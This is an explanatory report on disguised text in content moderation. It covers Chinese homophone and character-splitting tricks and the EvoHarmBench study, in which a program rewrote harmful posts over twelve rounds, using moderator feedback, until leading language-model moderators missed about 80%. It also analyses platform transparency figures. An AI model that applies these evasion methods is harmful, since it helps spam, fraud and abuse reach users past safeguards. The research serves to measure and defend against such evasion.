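*EvoHarmBench*, which researchers at Alibaba published in August 2026, starts from 5,002 posts that Chinese platforms had let through. Most of the tests described so far instead used texts that researchers had altered themselves or chosen to challenge a classifier. The benchmark measures how many of the posts leading language models miss before and after a program repeatedly rewrites them. Users can disguise a word in more ways in Chinese than in English.

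### How to disguise a Chinese word

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) reports 12,166 different characters in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. These characters have only 419 sounds if tones are ignored, so an average of 29 characters share each sound. A user can replace a character with another that sounds the same or similar, and readers can often work out the intended word from the sound.

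The table shows some mild examples from *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) and *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025).

| Disguise | Usual form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that sound alike | 理解 (li jie, "understand") | 李姐 (li jie, "Miss Li") |
| Characters that look alike | 赌博 ("gambling") | 堵搏 |
| Characters split into components | 炸弹 ("bomb") | 火乍弓单 |
| Digits that sound similar | 拜拜 (bai bai, "bye-bye") | 88 (ba ba) |
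| Latin letters | 智障 ("idiot") | zhi zhang |

Users also insert symbols between characters, replace words with emojis and use coded terms, some of which began as puns. For example, "harmonise" became slang for "censor". The Chinese word for "harmonise" sounds like the word for "river crab", so people protested against censorship by writing about river crabs.

A program can flag an English misspelling such as "haet" as suspicious because it is not a word. A Chinese sound-alike, however, usually consists of ordinary characters already in a model's vocabulary, and 李姐 may really refer to a Miss Li. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a spelling corrector must first work out which characters belong together.

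### Why disguise is so common

Chinese platforms have long used keyword filters to enforce political censorship as well as rules against abuse. In 2014, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues reposted messages that Weibo had censored, some unchanged and some with sound-alikes in place of the sensitive words. Weibo eventually removed the same share of both kinds, but the disguised posts stayed up three times as long, probably because they got past the keyword filter and human reviewers found them later. In a separate test, most readers understood 99% of the disguised posts, although they knew that some words had been replaced.

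Blocking every sound-alike was impractical. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that doing so could wrongly catch 20 million posts a day, a fifth of all messages on Weibo.

Platforms and regulators have tried to suppress the practice. In July 2022, Weibo announced a campaign against sound-alikes and deliberate misspellings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Weibo vows to regulate homonyms, ‘misspelt’ words*. China's internet regulator started a similar campaign in October 2024. According to China Digital Times, many users replied that platforms blocked so many words that ordinary people had to disguise what they wrote. In June 2026, the regulator targeted account names and profiles. Its notice, *关于开展“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动的通知*, lists sound-alikes, obscure words and emojis among the ways people insult others.

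Some Chinese users also add reassuring words, as the Aalto researchers did with "love". etnet's *抖音：近兩周處置17.8萬條色情低俗內容，處罰6.9萬個帳號* (2026) reports Douyin's announcement that some accounts had put hashtags such as "no bad suggestions" on vulgar posts to confuse its review system. Douyin acted against more than 15,000 such posts in two weeks. This figure covers only posts that Douyin found, so it does not show whether the hashtags ever worked.

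### Disguised comments on Weibo and Taobao

To test classifiers on disguises that people had actually used, Li, Du and colleagues collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic comments from Weibo, the shopping site Taobao and other sites, each with at least one disguised word. Two kinds of neural network that had correctly classified 86% to 90% of ordinary comments detected only 35% to 50% of the comments with one altered word and 33% to 47% of those with more than three.

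A single altered word therefore seems to cause most of the drop in detection, but some of these comments may have been hard to classify for other reasons. The researchers restored the original words by hand but did not publish the networks' detection rates on the restored comments, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

The TextShield defence first uses a translation model to convert disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. It then gives the classifier information about each character's meaning, shape and pronunciation. A substitute character usually changes the meaning but keeps either the shape or the sound, so the classifier still has some evidence of the original character even if the translation model fails to correct the substitution.

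With both steps, the networks detected 89% to 94% of comments with one altered word, and their accuracy on ordinary comments fell by no more than two percentage points. Two existing spelling correctors raised detection by at most about seven points for comments with one altered word and 16 points for those with more than three. This test is fairer than many in earlier sections because people wrote the disguises in it, while a program produced those used in training. However, the program imitated six kinds of disguise already common on Chinese platforms, and these covered more than 98% of the collected examples, so the result is weak evidence of how TextShield would handle a new kind.

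Li, Du and colleagues also tested commercial moderation services from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and NetEase. They used a Chinese version of TextBugger, which tries different alterations and uses the classifier's scores to choose among them. It got 81% to 94% of the texts past the services after altering fewer than two words per text on average. Against networks protected by TextShield, it succeeded 22% to 34% of the time. The classifiers had judged all the texts correctly before they were altered, so these rates exclude texts that would have been missed anyway. But the researchers used only software to check that the altered texts kept their meaning. Several of the researchers worked for Alibaba, which was already adding TextShield to its own service.

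### Language models and words that sound alike

Language models were trained on far more Chinese text than these networks were, including many puns. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps. A program replaced about 30% of the characters in 4,582 sentences with sound-alikes. Half of the sentences were offensive. GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over both classes, fell from 0.80 to 0.73 with sound-alikes and to 0.75 in a version with emojis. Three smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise offensive Chinese lost only 0.02 to 0.03 with sound-alikes and 0.04 to 0.06 with emojis.

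GPT-4o sometimes classified a text correctly without interpreting it correctly. In one offensive sentence, it identified a disguised insult but could not explain it, and it misread another disguised phrase as a reference to domestic violence.

Because the program took its substitutions from a fixed dictionary and people make up their own, Guo and colleagues collected 500 real comments from the social network Xiaohongshu in which words had been replaced by something that sounds similar. Half were offensive, and the rest were harmless wordplay or typing errors, so the test also measured false alarms.

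| Model | Offensive comments missed, of 250 | Harmless comments flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, with pronunciation added | 125 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with pronunciation added | 105 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1 score, 0.67, and still missed 46% of the offensive comments. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both missed a comment that literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but in Chinese sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". Both models took it literally. The researchers also asked five models to reason step by step, and all five missed more comments. In the building example, GPT-4o looked for sound-alikes and reported that there were none.

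The models had the most trouble with words replaced by other Chinese characters. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.57 on these and 0.89 on words replaced with Latin letters, which stand out in a Chinese sentence. Guo and colleagues did not test the comments with the original words restored, so the models might have missed some of them even without the substitutions.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether giving a model the text's pronunciation in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, helps. Xiao and colleagues report that adding pinyin made every model worse on sentences with sound-alikes. But in their results, GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.73 to 0.74 with Chinese instructions, while the smaller models did worse or stayed the same. Pinyin may therefore help only models that can already connect spelling and sound well. Even in the later study, GPT-4o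 missed half of the offensive comments when given pinyin.

### The 5,002 escaped posts

The posts in *EvoHarmBench* come from shopping sites, social networks and local-service platforms. They had passed moderation before users reported them. A language model selected posts that seemed to contain a disguise. Two moderation experts then independently labelled each post with its category, plain meaning and method of disguise, and a third checked the result.

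The collection has about 1,000 posts in each of five categories: advertising that lures users to contacts elsewhere, gambling and fraud, spam, pornographic content, and abuse. At least three fifths of the posts are commercial abuse or spam, and only a fifth are insults or other attacks on people. The researchers chose to make the categories equal in size, so the sizes do not show how common each category is on the platforms.

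In the first measurement, seven leading language models judged the posts exactly as users had written them. They missed an average of 38.4%.

| Moderator | Missed as written | Evaded and still recognisable after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
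| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

### Why 38.4% is not a platform's miss rate

The sample leaves out every disguised post that the platforms had caught. Suppose users publish 10,000 disguised posts and a platform's filter stops 9,500. A new model that misses 38% of the 500 escaped posts misses 190. Its miss rate for all disguised posts is 1.9% if it catches the other 9,500, but 11.4% if it misses a tenth of them. The benchmark cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because it includes none of those 9,500 posts.

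The comments that Li, Du and Guo's teams collected have a milder form of the same bias. They came from live websites, where researchers cannot find posts that a filter has already removed.

The selection process may have made the sample easier. A post was included only if someone reported it as harmful and a language model then noticed the disguise. The sample therefore leaves out posts that readers overlooked or welcomed, as well as disguises the model missed.

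The bias can also distort the ranking of the models. A model that resembles the filter these posts fooled is likely to share that filter's weaknesses and do badly on this sample. This could partly explain why the four Chinese models missed more posts than the three American ones. The paper doesn't report which filters the platforms used.

The result was also affected by the models' instructions, which were to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient, to protect ordinary users. Stricter instructions would probably reduce misses, but the benchmark cannot measure any increase in false alarms because every post in it breaks a rule.

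Some of the misses may result from the instructions. For advertising, the moderators were told to allow vague invitations such as "message me" unless the post gave an identifiable way to make contact. But the benchmark's scoring rules also cover promotional posts without contact details, so a moderator that followed its instructions on such a post could be marked as missing it.

### Twelve rounds with feedback

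For the second measurement, a program rewrote the posts in up to 12 rounds. It worked on 229 groups of 5 to 25 similar posts, applying the same approach to every post in a group. After each round, it received the moderator's verdict on each post and a short explanation. A language model then proposed a new approach, which the program kept only if it improved the group's score.

A rewritten post had to get past the moderator and keep its harmful meaning. A second model compared it with the original and rated how recognisable the meaning was on a scale s from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a number between 0 and 1:

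c = (s − 1) / 4

With b = 1 for a post that passes the moderator and b = 0 for one that does not, the score of a group of n posts is

group score = (1 / n) × Σ b × c

The simpler published rate counts a post as a success if b = 1 and c is at least 0.5, which means a rating of 3 or higher. Suppose a group has three posts: one passes with a rating of 5, one passes with a rating of 2, and the moderator blocks the third. The group score is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 0.42, but the published rate is 33% because only the first post counts as a success.

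By this measure, an average of 80.3% of posts evaded the seven models after 12 rounds, with most of the increase in the early rounds. The models had missed some posts even before the program changed them. Even if all of those posts count toward the 80.3%, at least 68% of the posts that the models had originally caught must have evaded them after the changes.

Abuse was the most resistant category, with an average rate of 62.5%, and GPT-5.5 kept it to 46.8%. The averages for the other categories were 78.0% for spam, 82.2% for advertising, 89.8% for gambling and fraud, and 91.7% for pornographic content. Abuse was possibly more resistant because an insult depends more on its words, while an advertisement can be worded in any way that lets the reader recover a contact or an offer. The paper does not report how much of each category the models missed before rewriting, so abuse may have been easier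 to detect from the start.

Selection bias cannot explain the whole increase. In one group of advertisements and one group of gambling promotions, the seven models caught every post as originally written. After 12 rounds of rewriting, 94.2% of the advertisements and 85.7% of the gambling promotions got through. Both groups were among the ten most vulnerable of the 229, so these results are not typical.

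The attacker in this experiment had advantages that few users have. Platforms rarely explain in detail why they blocked a post, and few would tolerate the roughly 60,000 submissions the program made to each moderator. Spammers and commercial operators with many accounts come closer to these conditions than a person who wants to insult someone. The researchers also tested each approach on the same posts they had used to develop it, so it might work less well on new ones.

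### How much the rewriting model matters

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrote the posts, judged the results and proposed new approaches. The researchers chose it partly because it was less likely than leading models to refuse. When they repeated the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro with other models in these roles, the success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and to 12.3% with GPT-5.5.

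Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, and rewriting them with Qwen3-32B raised the attacker's success rate by less than three percentage points. Rewriting with GPT-5.5 worked less well than leaving the posts unchanged, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or wrote something harmless in 79.5% of cases. Of the remaining posts, 60% got past Gemini and kept their meaning. The low success rate is therefore better evidence of GPT-5.5's refusals than of Gemini's strength as a moderator. Switching from Qwen3-32B to GPT-5.5 also changed the judge, and a stricter judge could explain part of the drop.

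The judge's ratings are only a rough guide to what people recognise. People checked 438 rewritten posts that had passed a moderator and recognised the harmful meaning in 356. The judge rated 272 of the posts as recognisable, and people agreed on 228 of those, giving the judge a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 64.0%.

The success rates in *EvoHarmBench* may be too high or too low. The judge overlooked many recognisable posts, which is why the paper calls the rates a conservative lower bound, but the judge also accepted some posts that people did not recognise as harmful. If the same error rates apply to the average of 80.3%, the true figure could be between 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the other posts had passed the moderator.

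The judge could also compare the post with the original, unlike readers on a platform or the participants in Yang and colleagues' reader study. For advertisements, a rating of 3 was enough even if a person would need considerable reasoning to recover the contact details.

Rewrites developed against one moderator also worked on others, though less well. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% got through and remained recognisable, which is 14 to 21 percentage points more than the same moderators had missed in the full set of unaltered posts. An attacker could therefore practise on one model and still gain some advantage against another, as in the 2019 attack on Perspective.

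### Training on examples from a platform

The researchers also tested whether ordinary training would protect three small open models. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half harmful and half harmless, covering the same five categories. The table shows the share of posts that evaded the models and stayed recognisable after 12 rounds.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
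|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, mostly on pornographic content, where the rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 20 groups with the original models, the standard deviation of the results was less than one percentage point, so the 0.2-point change for Qwen3-8B means little.

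The fine-tuning may still have improved the models' judgement of posts as users write them, but the paper reports no such test for the small models. The researchers also didn't train any model on the program's rewrites. They could use *EvoHarmBench* to test whether such adversarial training still helps when the program keeps searching for new wording afterwards.

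## What platform data show about the harm done by altered posts

The experiments described so far measure how many altered posts get past a classifier. The harm on a platform also depends on how many posts people alter, whether anything else stops those posts, and how many people see the rest. The most relevant public figures come from Meta, TikTok and reports required by EU law, but none of them list altered posts separately.

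### From missed posts to extra views

A simple formula shows what someone would need to know:

extra views = N × q × (m1 − m0) × (1 − r) × v

N is the number of violating posts, and q is the share of them that users alter. The classifier misses a share m0 of unaltered posts and m1 of altered ones. Other safeguards catch a share r of the missed posts before people see them, and each remaining post gets v views on average. The formula subtracts m0 because the classifier would have missed some altered posts even in their original spelling.

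Suppose, using invented numbers, that users publish a million violating posts and alter 5% of them. The classifier misses 20% of plain posts and 60% of altered ones, so it misses 30,000 of the 50,000 altered posts instead of 10,000. If other safeguards catch 30% of the posts the classifier misses, 14,000 of the additional 20,000 remain, and at 50 views each they add 700,000 views. Without any alterations, the posts missed would have received 7 million views, so the alterations add 10%. If users altered half of all violating posts, the alterations would add 7 million views and double the total.

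If r and v are the same for altered and plain posts, they cancel out of the comparison, as does N:

relative increase = q × (m1 − m0) / m0

In *NoisyHate*, Perspective's miss rate was 19% for clean texts and 33% for altered ones. At those rates, if 5% of violating posts were altered, views of violating posts would be less than 4% higher than if none were. The actual share is unknown, because the studies of altered spellings on Reddit, Instagram and TikTok do not report it.

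In practice, r and v probably differ. If other safeguards caught only 10% of the missed altered posts, perhaps because reviewers overlook the disguise, the extra views in the example would rise from 700,000 to a million. If altered posts instead got only 25 views each, perhaps because fewer people find them by searching, the extra views would fall to 175,000.

### What prevalence includes

Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to violating content. Meta estimates it by labelling samples of content, so it can include posts that every classifier missed, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In October 2021, Facebook's Guy Rosen put hate speech at five of every 10,000 views. He argued that prevalence shows "what violating content people see because we missed it", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Facebook disputes report artificial intelligence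 hate speech violence* (2021).

Prevalence combines views of posts the classifier would ordinarily miss with the extra views from altered posts. In the example, 22% of all violating posts get past the classifier, and prevalence would be the same if nobody altered anything and the classifier missed 22% of plain posts.

The latest figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which run to June 2026, show that prevalence stayed about the same in most policy areas. The one clear improvement listed was on Facebook, where views of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of all views to 0.07–0.08% within two quarters. Meta attributes this drop to language models that closed "enforcement gaps", but does not say whether those gaps included disguised posts.

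The estimate also depends on who labels the sample. In late 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, so new labelling practices alone seem to have raised the figure by about half. A labeller who does not know a code word will count the post as harmless, but one who reads closely is less likely to miss a misspelling such as "haet".

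In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. This could make the measure less independent of the moderation system. If the same text change causes both the moderation model and the model that labels the sample to misclassify a post, the post stays online and isn't counted in the prevalence estimate.

### Proactive rates and the leaked estimates of 2021

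Platforms also publish a proactive rate, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that the company found before anyone reported it. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 24% in its first reports to 95% in the second quarter of 2020, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled*. TikTok's worldwide rate for all violations was 99.1% in late 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

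A platform can have a high proactive rate and still miss almost all hateful posts. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 50 of them, 47 before anyone reports them. Its proactive rate is 94%, but 950 hateful posts are still online.

Facebook's situation in 2021 may have been similar. According to a Washington Post investigation of leaked documents, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, while its own researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. Both statements can be true because only the researchers' figure includes hate speech that Facebook never found.

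The Wall Street Journal had reported similar estimates. According to Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021), Facebook employees concluded that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 3% to 5% of hate-speech views. Citi Newsroom dates that assessment to March 2021. CBS News reported one researcher's estimate that Facebook caught less than 1% of hate speech in Afghanistan.

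Facebook objected that prevalence was the better measure. When its software was not certain enough to remove a post, Facebook showed it to fewer people instead. The low removal figures therefore partly reflect a high threshold for deletion, and do not show that the classifiers failed to recognise 95% of hate speech.

Disguising the wording of an abusive post on such a platform would have made little difference to its risk of deletion, since most hateful posts stayed up even in plain spelling. It could have had more effect on how many people saw the post, by lowering its classifier score enough to avoid demotion. The estimates are now more than five years old and predate Meta's use of large language models for moderation.

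### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025.

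Recall is the figure closest to 1 − m0, but its meaning depends on which posts a platform tested. The three published figures give a clue. If p is the share of violating items in the test, R the recall and P the precision, the share of wrong decisions is

1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − R) + R × (1/P − 1)]

The first term in the brackets stands for misses and the second for false alarms. Solving for p gives the last column of the table, assuming a platform calculated all three figures from the same items.

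| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most 2% |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
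| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

Snapchat's figures cannot come from a single set of items. They may be averages over countries, since Snapchat reported its results by country.

The test items for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube apparently resembled ordinary traffic, in which violations are rare, so high accuracy means little. If 1.08% of items break the rules, software that never flags anything is right 98.92% of the time, the same accuracy YouTube reports. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its software caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items, which is hard to reconcile with the extensive automated moderation YouTube also reports.

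TikTok's items, by contrast, must have been almost all violations. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of these decisions. These figures match TikTok's recall and precision, so its "recall" seems to be the share of discovered violations that software handled alone. Like a proactive rate, it leaves out posts that nobody found, so we cannot infer TikTok's miss rate from it.

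Facebook's recall of 0.52 is more informative and would put m0 at 0.48. But it covers every kind of violation, and the true recall is lower if the people or programs that labelled the items missed disguised posts.

Other published error rates cover wrongful removals and exclude harmful posts that moderation missed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For Facebook posts, it ranged by language from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta's newer measure, enforcement precision, was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026.

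EU rules don't require platforms to count disguised posts. The regulation that sets the reporting format, reproduced by Lexaris, sorts content by subject, such as hate speech, scams or self-harm. Platforms may add their own sub-categories, but disguised posts can fall under any subject, and under the rules, platforms should avoid counting an item twice.

Researchers cannot fill the gap with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The eight platforms sent it 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but the records describe each decision and do not include the post. Posts that a platform never acted on have no record.

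### What else can stop an altered post

Besides classifiers, Meta's 2025 report describes two tools that do not depend on understanding a text. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can post or take other actions. They hinder bots and would also slow an attacker who needs thousands of test messages, but they do not stop a person who posts one insult. Matching software finds identical and nearly identical copies of content that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Once a reviewer has removed an altered post, matching can catch its copies, unless each copy is altered differently enough.

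Platforms can also act against accounts. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU and closed 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically and nearly all for violating its rules on "account integrity". Closing an account before it posts prevents harm however its posts would have been spelled, but the operators of fake accounts and organised networks often return. Meta (2026) writes in its latest threat report that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them.

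Human review is the main protection against an insult from a genuine account. People made about half of Facebook's decisions to remove hateful posts in the EU in that period, and software alone made the other 453,083 of 923,388. The automated share was 11% for violence and incitement and 99% for spam. But software also selects much of what reviewers see, ranking posts by severity, how fast they spread and how likely they are to break the rules. An altered post that scores low on likelihood moves down the queue, though it may move back up if it spreads quickly.

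By then many people have seen the post. User reports also come late, because someone has to see a post before reporting it. In the formula, these safeguards mostly reduce v rather than increase r. If a report gets a post removed after 20 views instead of 50, it prevents 60% of the views the post would otherwise have had.

Platforms take no action on many of the reports they receive. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, counts nine actions per 100 items reported as illegal on Facebook, 19 on Instagram, 53 on YouTube and 64 on X in the second half of 2025. These differences do not show which platform handles reports best, because users may report more lawful posts on one platform than on another.

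The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried to avoid this problem by reporting only content it considered a violation. Its researchers reported 103 posts and 150 accounts on Instagram in January and February 2026. Instagram removed 7% of them, or about 18, according to Israel National News. Meta may have disagreed with some of the League's judgements. If the result is typical, user reports offer little protection against hateful posts, altered or not.

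People can contest a platform's decision to leave a post up. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary content in the EU and removed 190,252 items as a result. These removals show that first decisions miss violations, but Meta does not publish how many of the items were disguised. People who still disagree can turn to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

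### How moderation changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta raised the level of certainty its filters needed to remove a post. It also limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations, such as child exploitation and terrorism, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It now relies more on user reports for other violations.

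Removals fell quickly. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports declines of up to 50%, with 3.4 million hateful posts removed from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025. The Danish centre cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that wrongful removals in the United States also fell, by more than 75%.

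For violations that Meta's software no longer scans for, m0 is close to 1. A plain insult stays up until someone reports it, so disguising it brings almost no advantage before then. The disguise may help when the report is reviewed. A person can usually read "haet", but a language model may not, and such models have reportedly taken over half of Meta's human review requests. If a disguise fools both the first classifier and the model that reviews reports, r is lower for altered posts than for plain ones.

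Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules, and now permits some posts against immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to remove. This reduces N without changing what users write. It could partly explain why an outside study, described in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, found a sharp rise in abuse, while Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025. Both could be right if the study counted posts that Meta's new rules allow.

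TikTok still actively searches for content to remove, but with fewer moderators. It removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. The number of moderators for the region fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the latest count. The number of Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 to 11 between 2023 and 2025.

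People who don't know a language well find disguised words in it harder to recognise, and Meta's moderators are spread very unevenly across languages. The Danish centre counts 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators for Facebook and Instagram in the EU, but only two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. A moderator who reads Latvian is therefore unlikely to see an altered insult in that language unless Meta's software selects it or a user reports it.

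These changes probably reduced r for altered posts at both companies, but no published figure measures it. Even the data on automation are doubtful. X reported making nearly all its decisions in the EU database without automation, yet it made practically all of them on the day users created the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their own documents but marked no decision in the database as fully automated.

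### Documented cases

The 2014 Weibo test by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues came closest to showing that disguising harmful posts keeps them online. But it used messages that Weibo had censored, so it shows how disguise affects censorship rather than the moderation of abuse.

The posts in *EvoHarmBench* had passed moderation on Chinese platforms, but nobody tested whether the same filters would have stopped unaltered versions. Fairplay's testers misspelled their searches on Instagram, but the harmful posts they found may have used ordinary spelling.

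The documents leaked in 2021 include other posts that Facebook's detection missed, such as violent threats against transgender children and videos of car crashes with graphic injuries. The Verge Today's account does not attribute any of these failures to altered text.

### How much altered text could add

The strongest reason to think altered posts are a minor problem is that the classifier misses so many unaltered ones. Suppose users alter 5% of violating posts and the classifier misses all of them (m1 = 1). The largest possible increase in views then depends only on the share of unaltered violating posts the classifier misses.

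| Plain posts missed | Largest possible increase in views |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in the 2021 estimates for Facebook | 0.3% |
| 48%, from Facebook's reported recall | 5% |
| 20%, as in the invented example | 20% |
| 5% | 95% |

Altered text therefore matters most, in relative terms, on platforms that moderate plain text well. People also have more reason to alter their posts there, so q is likely to rise as classifiers improve. On a platform that leaves most plain insults online, fewer users need to disguise theirs, though some will anyway because they overestimate how much the platform removes.

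The opposing argument is that platforms cannot count harmful posts that neither their classifiers nor their reviewers recognise. This is true of proactive rates and apparently of TikTok's recall. The argument is weaker for prevalence estimates, at least for posts with misspelled words and as long as people label the sample.

The available figures suggest that, for hate speech on Facebook, misspellings add little to the large number of unaltered violating posts that classifiers already miss. This conclusion depends on q being small. If users altered half of all violating posts, the upper limit in the table's second row would be 54% instead of 5%. The figures are inconclusive for coded language and for platforms that catch most plain violations.

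Meta could narrow the uncertainty by having labellers note whether each violating post in the prevalence sample, which it already collects, contains altered text. In the example, altered posts account for 1.05 million of 7.7 million views, or about 14%. That figure would be an upper limit on the share of harm caused by the alterations, because some of those posts would have got through in plain spelling. At a prevalence of five in 10,000, a simple random sample would need two million views to find 1,000 views of hate speech, but labellers would have to check only those 1,000 for altered text.
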